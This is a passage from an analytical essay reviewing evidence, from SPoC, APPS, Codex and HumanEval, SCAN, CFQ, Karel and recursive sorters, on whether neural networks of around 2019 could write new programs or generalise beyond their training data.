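The first translation of a line was right about 85% of the time. If mistakes were independent, only 9% of 15-line programs would have every line right (0.85¹⁵). The real figure was higher because mistakes tended to occur in the same programs, but errors in single lines still added up to break most programs.

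The scores for unseen annotators probably overstate the system's ability to write new programs. Each problem had about 27 solutions, so the training set usually included other people's programs for the same problem. The scores for unseen problems are better evidence. With 100 attempts, the 2019 system wrote working programs for about 620 of the 1,820 descriptions in that set. Those descriptions covered only 158 problems, so the system wrote at most 158 different functions, but it had trained on no solutions to any of those problems.

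About 26% of the lines, such as those with only a bracket, had no pseudocode, and Zhong and colleagues point out that Kulal and colleagues' system received the correct code for these. Zhong and colleagues' own system, published in May 2020, did better even without this help. It checked that brackets matched and that every variable had been declared before use. They also examined 200 lines for which none of the translations worked. In 47.5% of them the network had failed despite clear pseudocode, but in 23.5% the pseudocode was wrong, and in another 15% the annotator had mistyped a variable's name.

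So premise (4), that learning systems cannot write new programs, was false for C++ as well as for the small search languages, if new text or a new function is enough to make a program new. SPoC is not evidence that learning systems could devise new algorithms, because people had supplied all the algorithms.

### Tools for programmers

By 2019 programmers could also use neural models in their editors. Microsoft's IntelliCode, trained on thousands of popular GitHub projects, improved the list of commands that an editor offers as someone types. Microsoft claimed that it put the most likely commands for the context at the top. But the list contained only commands that already existed, so IntelliCode fell far short of writing programs.

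Jacob Jackson released Deep TabNine in July 2019. He built it on GPT-2 and trained it on about two million files from GitHub. It could suggest several tokens at once, often the rest of a line, in many programming languages. Jackson claimed that it used clues in names and comments that ordinary completion tools missed. The model needed more computing power than most laptops had, so at first it ran on TabNine's servers and users had to send their code there.

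Impressive suggestions in an editor are weak evidence about premise (4). The programmer decides what to write, accepts the good suggestions and deletes the bad ones. GitHub also contains a lot of duplicate code, so a perfect suggestion may be a copy. Tests on unseen problems would have been more informative. When OpenAI ran such a test on TabNine in 2021, TabNine solved very few of the problems.

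In *A Partial Survey on AI Technologies Applicable to Automated Source Code Generation*, Loaiza, Wheeler and Birdwell (2019) called code completion promising because the system has to write only a small fragment and a programmer is there to correct it.

### What was fair to say in December 2019

Loaiza and colleagues wrote their survey in September 2019 at the Institute for Defense Analyses, for a US Army project aimed at cheaper and faster software. They concluded that automatic code generation was "not a solved problem", that many methods had worked only in laboratories or on small problems, and that anyone who needed large-scale software should nearly always use conventional methods. They also expected research to speed up. They noted that one system turned screenshots into code with 77% accuracy, but wrote that soldiers' apps would arguably need 99% or more. SPoC's 34.2% on unseen problems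 was much further from that standard, even with every step spelled out.

An informed observer that December could fairly have agreed with them, and could also fairly have said that no published system could reliably take a goal stated in English, work out the steps and write a 15-line program in an ordinary programming language. Writing a whole codebase, which was Chollet's example, was far beyond what these systems could do.

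SPoC's results on unseen problems had already shown that neural networks could do more than repeat programs from their training sets. The evidence was too limited to support Chollet's further claim that no amount of data would help. The research systems had learned from small collections, such as the 533 Hearthstone cards, the 76,000 functions of Hashimoto and colleagues, and the roughly 100,000 pairs used to train the better of the first two CoNaLa models. Deep TabNine had learned from far more code, but its suggestions in an editor could not show how many complete programs it would get right.

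## Models of 2019 size tested on unseen problems

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on how well a language model of 2019 could program. The researchers trained GPT-2 on a large amount of code and ran the programs it wrote. They collected 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practise and compete. A typical problem is nearly 300 words long and states a goal without giving the steps, so it demands much more than translating SPoC's line-by-line pseudocode did.

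### GPT-2 on programming problems

GPT-2 had learned from web pages, which contain fairly little code, so the team trained its largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 30 GB of Python from GitHub. Then they fine-tuned it by training it further on examples of the task itself, using 5,000 of the problems with human-written solutions. They held out the other 5,000 for testing. A program counted as a solution only if it passed every test for its problem, and the held-out problems averaged 21 tests each.

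| Level | Held-out problems | Solved by one program | Solved by the best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 1,000 | 13 (1.3%) | 36 (3.6%) |
| Interview | 3,000 | 21 (0.7%) | 31 (1.0%) |
| Competition | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 5,000 | 34 (0.68%) | 67 (1.34%) |

In one problem GPT-2 solved, the program is given a string of digits and must count the runs of neighbouring digits that form an even number. The string 1234 has ten runs, of which six are even: 2, 4, 12, 34, 234 and 1234. GPT-2's program uses one loop to pick a run's first digit and a second loop inside it to pick the last. It turns each run into a number and adds one to the total if that number is even. The program passed all 18 tests.

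A good programmer would notice that a run is even whenever its last digit is even. In 1234, the 2 ends two runs and the 4 ends four, so the answer is 2 + 4 = 6. This shortcut takes one step per digit. GPT-2 missed it and used the obvious method of checking every run, which takes about 50 million checks for a string of 10,000 digits. Double loops and tests for evenness are both common in Python, so the program could be new only in how it combines them.

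One problem that GPT-2 failed asks for the number of ways to choose two lists, a and b, each containing m whole numbers from 1 to n. List a must never decrease, b must never increase, and no item in a may be larger than the item in the same position in b. GPT-2 wrote a standard routine for counting combinations, which was the right tool, but it multiplied two of the routine's results together and failed every test. The correct method is to write a followed by b backwards, which gives a single list of 2m numbers that never decreases, and to count the possible lists. If n and m are both 2, there are five (1111, 1112, 1122, 1222 and 2222), but GPT-2's formula gives 1.

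### Doubts about the 34 solutions

Some of the solutions may have been in the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding every GitHub project that matched a list of keywords, including "codeforces", "interview" and "solution". They also discarded code containing functions with the same opening lines as those supplied with many of the problems. But solutions could easily be in a project with an uninformative name, and the second filter does little to catch solutions to problems that come without an opening line, such as the one about even numbers. This is a realistic worry, because *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) mentions more than ten public projects with solutions to Codeforces problems, some of which are in APPS.

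Hendrycks and colleagues argued that memorisation could not explain all the results, since a model that only memorised should do equally well at every difficulty. This argument is weak because a model that memorised would also do best on easy problems, which have shorter solutions that more people have probably posted.

Other solutions may have passed by luck. Some problems had only two or three tests, and if the answer is always "YES" or "NO", a bad program can easily get two right. The team checked this by hand for GPT-Neo, a 2021 model with 2.7 billion parameters. Eight of its 12 passes on problems with two tests were false, as was one of its six passes on problems with three tests. The team pointed out that these errors were under 1% of all the problems with so few tests, but this is not very reassuring because the model solved only about 1% of problems.

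Nobody reported a similar check for GPT-2. If it also had nine false passes, 25 of its 34 solutions would remain, or 0.5%. Even if half of the 34 were false, 17 would remain. If any of those 17 was absent from the training set, premise (4), that learning systems cannot write new programs, is false. It would be surprising if the filters had missed all 17, but nobody has ruled it out.

The model's design and initial weights dated from 2019, but it learned to program in 2021. The result is therefore evidence about what somebody could have built in 2019, rather than about the systems that existed then. It is consistent with the fair view at the time that no system could reliably write a program from a stated goal.

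### Codex and a set of new problems

Chen and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, avoided contamination by writing their own set of 164 problems, called HumanEval. Each problem gives the opening line of a Python function and a short description, often with examples, and has about eight tests on average. They used it to test Codex, a series of GPT models trained further on 159 GB of Python from GitHub.

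Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. Writing exactly k programs and checking them would give a very noisy estimate, so they had the model write a larger number, n, and counted how many of these, c, were correct. For one problem, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n are all wrong. If a model writes five programs and two are correct, there are ten ways to draw two of the five, and in three of them both programs are wrong. So pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. The reported score is the average over all 164 problems, with n set to 200.

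| Model | Parameters | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 12 million | 2.0% | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| Codex | 85 million | 8.2% | 12.8% | 22.4% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 679 million | 16.2% | 25.7% | 41.0% |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |
| TabNine (largest free model) | not given | 2.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |

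GPT models without the extra training on code scored close to zero, and the one with 12 billion parameters solved no problems when given one attempt at each. TabNine, the completion tool, did about as well as the smallest Codex model. The test used TabNine's free model from 2021, so the score is weak evidence about the paid product or the version Jackson released in 2019.

The middle rows matter most for the argument about 2019 because the largest GPT-2 falls in size between the Codex models with 679 million and 2.5 billion parameters. Those models solved 16% and 21% of the problems on the first attempt. Even the model with 300 million parameters, a fifth the size of the largest GPT-2, solved 13% (about 22 problems) on the first attempt and 36% with 100 attempts.

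These problems are much easier than those in APPS, and writing them by hand did not guarantee that they were new. One is to write a function that tests whether a number is prime, a common beginners' exercise. Others are less familiar, such as adding up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, counting positions from 0, so that 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 5 + 7 = 12. The largest Codex model got this one right in 17% of its attempts.

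Another problem supplies a function that splits a text into groups of three letters and moves the first letter of each group to the end, turning "abcdef" into "bcaefd". The model must write a function that undoes this. The largest Codex succeeded about once in 200 attempts, with a program that moves the last letter of each group back to the front. GitHub may contain that exact function, but it seems very unlikely to contain most of the other correct functions Codex wrote.

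Codex did much worse on problems that combined many steps. Chen and colleagues wrote problem descriptions by chaining simple instructions, such as "convert the string to lowercase", from a set of 13. Each added instruction cut the largest model's success rate by a factor of two or three. If the rate halved with each added step, a model that solved 80% of one-step problems would solve only 5% of five-step ones. Chen and colleagues noted that a person who can chain two such steps can generally chain any number.

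### Whether anyone could have built it in 2019

OpenAI collected the code used to train Codex in May 2020, just before the release of GPT-3. Most of it must already have been on GitHub in 2019, since programmers had been uploading code there for more than a decade. A lack of code was therefore not much of an obstacle that year.

Computing power is a more serious caveat for the largest Codex model. Training it on code took hundreds of petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the number of calculations a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ per second. The small models needed far less. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token. Codex was trained on 100 billion tokens, so the 300-million-parameter model would have needed around 1.8 × 10²⁰ calculations, or two petaflop/s-days.

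GPT-2 itself probably needed more than that. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) reports that its training went through 40 GB of text about 12 times. That is roughly 120 billion tokens, which works out at about 10²¹ calculations for the largest version. Codex's makers started with models already trained on ordinary text, but found to their surprise that this sped up training without improving the final result.

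OpenAI could very probably have trained a model in 2019 that solved over a tenth of these problems on the first attempt. This estimate assumes that the refinements made between GPT-2 and Codex did not matter much. One of them was a way of dividing code into about 30% fewer tokens.

### Unseen programs and unseen kinds of material

GPT-2 would probably have produced something useless if asked for a Python function in 2019, and the plain GPT model with 12 billion parameters scored zero on HumanEval. But that larger model had seen very little code of any kind, so its score is weak evidence that language models cannot write new programs.

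Premise (4) is about programs that are absent from the training set, so the fair test is to train a model on plenty of code and ask for a program that the code does not include. A person who had read thousands of novels but hardly any Python would also fail HumanEval, but that would not show that people cannot write new programs. After training on Python, GPT models of the same design solved some of the problems at every model size tested.

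Other results also suggest that a model's training data mattered more than its size. A GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters, whose training data was 8% GitHub code, scored 6.4% on HumanEval, lower than the score of a Codex model with 85 million parameters. On APPS, GPT-3 solved three of the 5,000 problems, while the GPT-2 model that solved 34 was less than a hundredth of its size. Hendrycks and colleagues had shown GPT-3 only two worked examples with each problem and had not trained it further. About 59% of its programs for introductory problems could not run because they had syntax errors.

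Kinds of material differ by degree, with no sharp line between them. Solutions to competition problems are also written in Python, but they need methods that are rare in ordinary code, and GPT-2 solved none of these problems. A critic could also reply that a general intelligence should cope with unfamiliar kinds of material. That may well be right, but it is an objection to calling these models general and does not support (4).

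### Models that had read about code

In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), Austin, Odena and colleagues tested models at Google that fell between these extremes. The training data included web pages that discuss code, such as tutorials and question-and-answer sites, but did not specifically include source code files. These pages made up 18.7 billion of 2.81 trillion tokens, or 0.7%. The models ranged from 244 million parameters, which is within GPT-2's range, to 137 billion.

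The team paid people to write 974 basic Python problems, each with three tests. A typical solution had five lines. Each model was given a few solved examples and the tests, then wrote 80 programs per problem. The largest model solved 59.6% of the problems with at least one of its 80 programs, and each doubling in the number of parameters raised this share by about the same number of percentage points. *CodeGen* (2022) reported that larger models trained on more data were also better at writing programs over several steps.

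On a subset of 100 problems, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 35% and the largest model solved 63%. Extending a line through those two points down to GPT-2's size gives a little under 20%. This estimate is very rough, but it suggests that small models could solve some problems and that the ability to program did not appear suddenly at some larger size. Fine-tuning on just 374 problems added about ten points at most sizes.

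Austin and colleagues checked their models' successes by writing harder tests for 50 problems. The largest model had solved 33 of these by the original tests and still solved 29 by the harder ones, so about 12% of its apparent successes were false. In one false success, the task was to remove the first and last occurrence of a letter from a word. Every program that passed the original tests removed all the occurrences, and those tests never used a word in which the letter appeared more than twice. If 12% of Codex's successes were also false, the score of its 300-million-parameter model would fall from 13.2% to 11.6%.

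Very occasionally, a program had the expected answers written into it. One task was to decide whether a number belongs to a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63. The only member of the sequence in the tests was 383, and the model wrote a program that accepts only that number.

The team checked for contamination by comparing the reference solutions with the training data line by line. Only 32 of the 974 solutions (3.3%) had more than half their lines in a single training document. The check would miss a solution with different variable names, but the overlap is far too small for literal copying to explain a score of 59.6%.

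However, the models' mistakes show the influence of familiar programs. When asked for the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, the model returned the largest digit, so for 1, 2 and 3 it would give 3 instead of 321. Finding the largest item in a list is a very common exercise. Chollet and Marks might have predicted this kind of error, which was typical of the problems the model did worst on. But it is only a tendency, since the same model solved most of the problems.

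The largest model was also surprisingly bad at predicting a program's output for a given input. It was right at most 29% of the time, with or without other help. Austin and colleagues thought that a model should be able to do this before anyone claims that it understands the programs it writes. That is a reasonable requirement for understanding, but a program that passes its tests works whether or not the model that wrote it could predict its output.

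### How much GPT-2 copied

GPT-2 did store some of its training text word for word. Carlini and colleagues used it to generate a large number of passages, then looked for ones it seemed to have memorized. One sign was that GPT-2 gave a passage a high probability even though an ordinary file-compression program could not shrink it much. They selected 1,800 suspected copies, which OpenAI checked against the training set. Of these, 604 were confirmed as copies, and 31 of those contained computer code.

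About a third of the passages the team checked were copies, but GPT-2 copied less often than that overall, because the team had deliberately chosen the passages most likely to be copies. With one of their three ways of generating text, they produced 200,000 passages, checked no more than 600 of them, and found 191 copies. That is about one in a thousand of all the passages generated, but the true rate must be somewhat higher because they did not check the rest.

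Some of the copies were very long. Starting from one piece of code, the team got GPT-2 to continue until it had reproduced an entire file of 1,450 lines. Judged by Gabel and Su's figures, this was certainly a copy. A model can therefore produce a long, good program without composing any of it.

Models were more likely to copy text that was repeated in their training data, and larger models copied more. One web page in the training set contained many links, some of them dozens of times. Given only the standard opening of such a link, the largest GPT-2 reproduced every one that occurred at least 33 times. The medium version reproduced half of these and the smallest none. A solution to a popular exercise probably appears on GitHub far more than 33 times, so a correct answer to it is weak evidence that a model can write anything new. A model is less likely to reproduce a solution verbatim if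 it appears only once, though Carlini and colleagues did extract some strings that were in a single document.

*How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) compared text from four language models, including GPT-2, with the models' training data. The models produced new short combinations of words less often than human writers did, but produced new whole-sentence structures at least as often. They also copied a few passages of more than 1,000 words. These results fit the pattern Gabel and Su found in human code.

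For Codex, Chen and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which fewer than 0.1% of the generated pieces of code appeared to match the training data, and most of those were expressions that many programmers use. The real figure may be higher, since the search could have missed renamed copies. But it would have to be hundreds of times higher for copying to account for most of what Codex wrote, and a copied program would pass the tests only if somebody had already solved the same problem.

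## How far these systems generalised beyond their training

A held-out problem may still be very similar to the training set. Chollet's argument of 2017 is about what happens when it is not. In his Keras Blog post he reasoned from the geometry of neural networks, in four steps:

1. A network treats its input as a point in a space with many dimensions, and each layer moves the point. Gradient descent needs these movements to be smooth, so the whole network is a continuous map from inputs to outputs.
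2. Training fits the map to examples. This works only if a suitable map exists, training can find it, and the examples cover the space densely.
3. Most programs are not maps of this kind. For most tasks, either no network of practical size could do the job or training would not find the right weights.
4. So networks achieve only "local generalization", and their outputs stop making sense when inputs differ even slightly from the training data. People are capable of "extreme generalization", which means adapting to situations they have never met with little or no new data.

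His example was landing a rocket on the moon. A network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches, while engineers who know the physics need only one or a few.

### A network that writes code need not be the program

Ordinary neural networks do compute continuous functions, but continuity excludes less than it seems to. Sorting is continuous, since changing a 5 in a list to 5.01 changes the sorted list by only 0.01. A smooth curve can even fit a rule that jumps back and forth if the inputs are separate points, as the tokens in text are. For example, cos(πn) equals 1 at every even whole number n and −1 at every odd one.

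The fixed number of steps is a more serious limit. A network without loops does the same amount of calculation for every input of a given size, while many programs run for as long as they need. In a companion post on the Keras Blog, *The future of deep learning*, Chollet made a partial exception for recurrent networks, which apply the same layers at each step of a sequence. He described them as geometric transformations "repeatedly applied inside a for loop", but still thought them extremely limited. A language model also works in a loop, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next prediction.

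The third step is about networks that do a program's job themselves. A network that writes `return sorted(xs)` doesn't have to sort anything, because Python sorts the list, whatever its length. The network has to map descriptions to programs, and those programs need not be continuous maps. Chollet listed programming and sorting as examples of the same limitation, but a network could be bad at one and good at the other. RobustFill had already reported that a network solved more spreadsheet tasks by writing programs than by producing the answers directly.

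A version of his argument applies to the map from descriptions to programs, where a small change in the description can require a small or large change in the program. Changing "ascending" to "descending" in a request might change one token of the code, but changing "largest number" to "largest prime number" requires adding a test for primes. If networks generalise only locally, they should write good code for requests similar to those in training and bad code for others, which experiments can check.

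### What counts as outside the data

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, published a similar critique in January 2018 and thanked Chollet, among others, for comments. The paper, *Deep Learning*, lists ten concerns and argues that engineers would have to supplement deep learning with other techniques to reach AGI. TechTalks' *The limits and challenges of deep learning* (2018) quotes his complaint that deep learning "currently lacks a mechanism for learning abstractions through explicit, verbal definition". Marcus also claimed that deep learning is effective only at interpolation, or prediction between the training points, and not at extrapolation beyond them.

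Whether a system interpolates between its training examples depends on what "between" means. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the standard geometric definition, under which a new point counts as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training points. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For three points in two dimensions, it is a triangle.

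When data have many dimensions, almost no new points fall inside the convex hull of the training data. Mathematicians have proved that, for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the training set has more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d points. That is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions, and even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. Balestriero and his co-authors also described such photographs by features from a trained network. With ten of these features, 92% of test images fell inside the hull, but with 30 none did. Because networks classify such images well, the researchers concluded that all these networks extrapolate and that the hull is a poor guide to how well a network will do.

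The result from Balestriero and colleagues is a good reply to the claim that networks can only interpolate, if "interpolate" has its geometric meaning. It is a much weaker reply to Chollet, who said that networks need dense examples. Suppose all the data lie on a circle. The convex hull of the training points is a polygon, and a new point on the circle always falls outside it, but with a thousand training points the new point will usually have very close neighbours. The test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so Balestriero and colleagues did not show that networks can handle a different kind of data.

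Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, accepted Marcus's distinction but argued that models will often extrapolate more easily if they capture the global structure of the data instead of just fitting it point by point. They showed this for two popular models of language. On this view, how far a network generalises depends on its inductive bias. To measure generalisation, researchers needed test problems that were unfamiliar in a specific way, and several teams built them by controlling how familiar parts combined.

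### Commands for an imaginary robot

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in very simple English, each paired with the sequence of actions it calls for. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. The commands use 13 different words, and the sequences use six different actions. Each sequence is in effect a short program without loops, so the task resembles a tiny version of turning English into code. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks from scratch and tested them on commands they had held out of training in several ways.

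| Held-out commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on that command alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on that command alone | 1.2% |

The first result is evidence against the idea that networks need dense examples. A network trained on only 4% of the commands, or about 840, got about 93% of the others right. With 2% it got 54% right, and with 1% it got 5%. But these tests were easier than they sound, because even in the 2% training set, every test command without "and" or "after" had already appeared, eight times on average. The network mostly had to join parts it had already seen.

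The gap between "turn left" and "jump" shows that the networks depended on training examples that used an action in many positions. The action LTURN appeared in many positions, through commands such as "walk left", but JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump". The training examples also included "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", which would be enough for a person to understand "jump twice".

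Even the success with "turn left" was odd. In one typical run, the network got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong. All 45 of its errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. Applying a rule such as "to do x and y, do x, then do y" would have avoided all of them.

Lake and Baroni admitted that the "jump" test may be unfair, because nothing in the training data shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. So they added combinations with "jump" to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3% with eight added, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. The networks could learn to use the new word, but they needed dozens of examples where a person would need one.

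*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested networks on new arrangements, such as "jump around right", of words they had already seen in combination. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that this study found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation but still concluded that the networks did not learn to compose. It also reports that convolutional networks, which look at a sequence through overlapping windows, did better than recurrent ones, though their errors followed no pattern. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported a substantial improvement from a new network design. The 1.2% result therefore depended on the particular networks and their training.

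### Questions for a database

SCAN is a toy task, and its held-out sets are rather arbitrary. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced a more realistic test, CFQ, with 239,357 questions about films, people and companies. One is "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?" The network must translate each question into SPARQL, a language for querying databases. For "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 stands for a name, the correct query is `select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`. A query is a small program, so CFQ directly tests whether a network can write new programs.

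A computer generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules each one used. Keysers and colleagues called each rule an atom and each way of combining rules a compound. They chose training and test sets with nearly the same atoms but very different compounds. For example, a network might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"

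They measured the difference in compounds as

D = 1 − Σ pₖ^0.1 × qₖ^0.9,

where pₖ is the share of compound k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no compound in common. A compound with a 20% share of the test set adds 0.2 to the sum if it is equally common in training, about 0.13 if it is a hundred times rarer there, and nothing if it is absent. The measure therefore depends mostly on whether the network has met each compound at all.

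| Network | Random test set | Test sets with the most different compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% |
| Transformer, the design behind GPT-2 | 98.5% | 17.9% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% |

Each network trained on about 96,000 questions in both cases. Networks trained on a tenth as many still scored above 95% on the random test set, so a shortage of data was not the main problem. Between the two extremes, accuracy fell steadily as D rose. Differences in D accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 11% to 22% for differences in length.

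The most common mistake was to leave out part of the question. For "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", the best network produced a query that omitted "female". That query would run without an error but might return the wrong person.

*-CFQ* (2020) reports that accuracy also fell with D in networks designed specifically for this kind of generalisation. But all three original networks started from random weights and trained only on the task's examples. Keysers and colleagues suggested trying networks that had first trained on ordinary text, as GPT-2 had.

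### Programs for Karel

In *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019) tested a network that writes programs with loops and conditions in Karel, a teaching language. In Karel, a robot walks around a grid, avoids walls, and puts down or picks up markers. The network receives five pairs of grids and writes a program that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The program must also work on a sixth pair that the network doesn't receive.

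Researchers reproduced a leading 2018 network, trained it on the original randomly generated data, and then changed the test.

| Test set | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original test set | 73.5% |
| The same programs, with more varied grids | 27.9% |
| Programs with a "while" loop inside an "if" | 2.2% |
| Programs with a "while" loop inside another | 0.6% |
| Programs with a single action | 16.0% |

The second row is remarkable because the programs had not changed. The original grids had fewer markers in each pile, and the score fell as low as 0.04% on crowded grids with tall piles.

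The last row, for programs with a single action, is even more surprising. Karel has only five actions, so there are only five such programs, and a simple search would find the right one almost at once. But every program in the training set had at least two actions, including at least one "move". The network did better as programs got longer, reaching 73% with eight actions, even though longer programs should be harder to find.

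When Shin and his co-authors trained the same network on more varied grids, it solved between 57% and 80% of the problems on each new set of grids. On the grids where it had scored 0.04%, it now scored 69%. More data did not always help as much. Adding 20,000 action-only programs of each length from one to 20 raised the score on single actions only from 16% to 20%.

They also tested the networks on 36 exercises that teachers had written for students. The original network solved four and the one trained on varied grids solved seven. The exercises often gave only one pair of grids, so the team also varied the number of pairs during training. The original network then solved 12 and the other solved 11.

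Shin and colleagues had to work out by hand which features of the data to vary. *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) describes an automatic method that did about as well on Karel and better on DeepCoder's list programs. Both methods improved generalisation by broadening the training set to cover the new problems better, as Chollet would have predicted.

The failures also help explain why so many systems of the time combined a network with a search, which will try combinations that were not in the network's training data. SketchAdapt, for instance, handled the unfamiliar check for odd numbers far more often than its network did alone.

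### Longer lists and longer numbers

A network that carries out an algorithm itself, instead of writing a program to do it, often fails on inputs longer than those it was trained on. In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) studied networks that learn from traces, which are step-by-step records of an algorithm running. One network learned bubble sort, which repeatedly goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. After training on lists of at most two numbers, it sorted every list of two, two out of 30 lists of three, and no list of eight. Another network learned quicksort from lists of five. It sorted every list of seven, 73% of lists of 11, and no list of 70.

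A network of the same kind did much better at addition. After training on numbers of up to three digits, it correctly added numbers of up to 5,000 digits, so failure on longer inputs was common but not universal.

The researchers suspected that the sorting networks depended on irrelevant features of the examples, such as their length. They rewrote the traces to use recursion, in which a procedure solves a problem by calling itself on a smaller one. The network's memory is cleared at the start of each call, so it can't keep track of how long the whole list is. With the new traces, the networks sorted every test list, including lists of 90 numbers for bubble sort and 70 for quicksort.

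Recursion also made a proof possible. Each call involves only a small number of possible situations, however long the list. If V is the set of these situations, M(i) is what the network does in situation i and P(i) is what the correct algorithm does, it is enough to check that

M(i) = P(i) for every i in V.

Cai and colleagues proved that their networks would be right on every valid input by checking all the cases. This is a counterexample to the fourth step of Chollet's argument, at least if that step is a claim about all networks trained by gradient descent.

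However, somebody had to write the recursive algorithm to produce the traces, so the network learned to carry out a program that already existed. The researchers also had to put the recursion in the right places. When they used it in only one of the three places where bubble sort needs it, the network again failed on every list of eight items.

A network that writes source code can handle long lists, because a loop in Python runs as many times as necessary. The SCAN results for longer sequences of actions suggest that it would still have trouble writing long programs.

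### Training networks to combine what they know

In their SCAN paper, Lake and Baroni suggested exposing a network to many learning problems with similar rules, so that it would have to discover what the rules had in common. Six years later, they reported success with this approach in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a network on a constantly changing stream of tasks that required it to combine known parts in new ways, and concluded that a network can be as systematic as people if its training optimises that skill.

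*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* supports them with its finding that, after similar training, a network could learn rules from a few examples in its input and apply those rules to combinations of colours and animals missing from the examples.

The particular combinations in the test were new to these networks, but the skill of combining things was not, because they had practised it in training. People have also had years of practice at combining words by the time anyone asks them what "dax twice" means. These results count against the claim that learning from examples can't produce systematic rules, though they are no defence of the networks of 2017.

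Networks trained in the ordinary way still did poorly on unfamiliar programs in a test from April 2026. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) gave several kinds of network a few inputs and outputs of a hidden program and asked for its output on a new input. All of them did almost perfectly on programs like those in training. The table shows their results on unfamiliar ones.

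| Training programs | Test programs | Best rival method | New system's first guess | New system after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift a list by 1 to 5 places | Shift by 6 to 10 | 3% | 0% | 99% |
| Shift by 7 to 9 places | Shift by 1 to 3 | about 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Single operations | Two operations in a row | 29% | 17% | 91% |

The Neural Language Interpreter, a new system, invents its own small programming language. One network turns examples of a task into a sequence of tokens, and another carries out the tokens one at a time. If the result is wrong, the system adjusts the sequence by gradient descent until it fits the examples. In the first test, token 231 came to mean a shift of one place and token 476 a shift of two. To shift a list by eight places, which it had never done in training, the system used token 231 four times and token 476 twice.

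This is close to what Chollet had forecast in his companion post, networks that combine learned geometric steps with loops and other parts of ordinary programs. The team thanked him for early conversations about the design. The system is still very limited. It has no conditionals and can't represent an operation with a variable, such as "add k". On DeepCoder's list programs, it coped better than a related system with longer programs but worse with new operations.

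The rival networks were small and had trained only on these tasks, so their scores provide little evidence about large language models. None of these experiments required a network to write in a programming language absent from its training set. Doing so would test Marcus's complaint about verbal definitions more directly, because people can put all the rules of a programming language into words in a manual.

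### The form of premise (2) that the evidence supports

Even on the hardest CFQ tests, networks wrote correct queries for roughly 2,000 of the 12,000 test questions. If induction yielded only the cases in the examples, as premise (2) claims on its crudest reading, every score on new commands and questions would have been zero.

The evidence supports a weaker form of (2), that a network with ordinary training is reliable only on new cases whose parts combine in ways its examples cover well. Reliability is a matter of degree, since accuracy on CFQ fell gradually as the combinations became less familiar. The claim also applies only to certain networks, not to induction in general, because the recursive sorters and the networks that were trained to combine things also learned from examples.

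The weaker premise does not establish premise (4), that these systems cannot write new programs. Premise (4) would follow only if every new program combined its parts in a very unfamiliar way, and most do not. Gabel and Su found that nearly every line of human code, apart from its names, already exists somewhere else, and much everyday programming consists of arranging such lines to suit a new purpose. A network that generalises only locally can do some of this arranging.

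A network trained to write programs would probably do badly where a program needs an unusual structure, as the Karel network did with one loop inside another. Trying many candidates might not help. Lake and Baroni found that when their networks made an error, they had almost always given the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. A really new algorithm usually has an unusual structure, so these results are a fair reason to doubt that such a network would find one without a search.

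## What narrow and general mean

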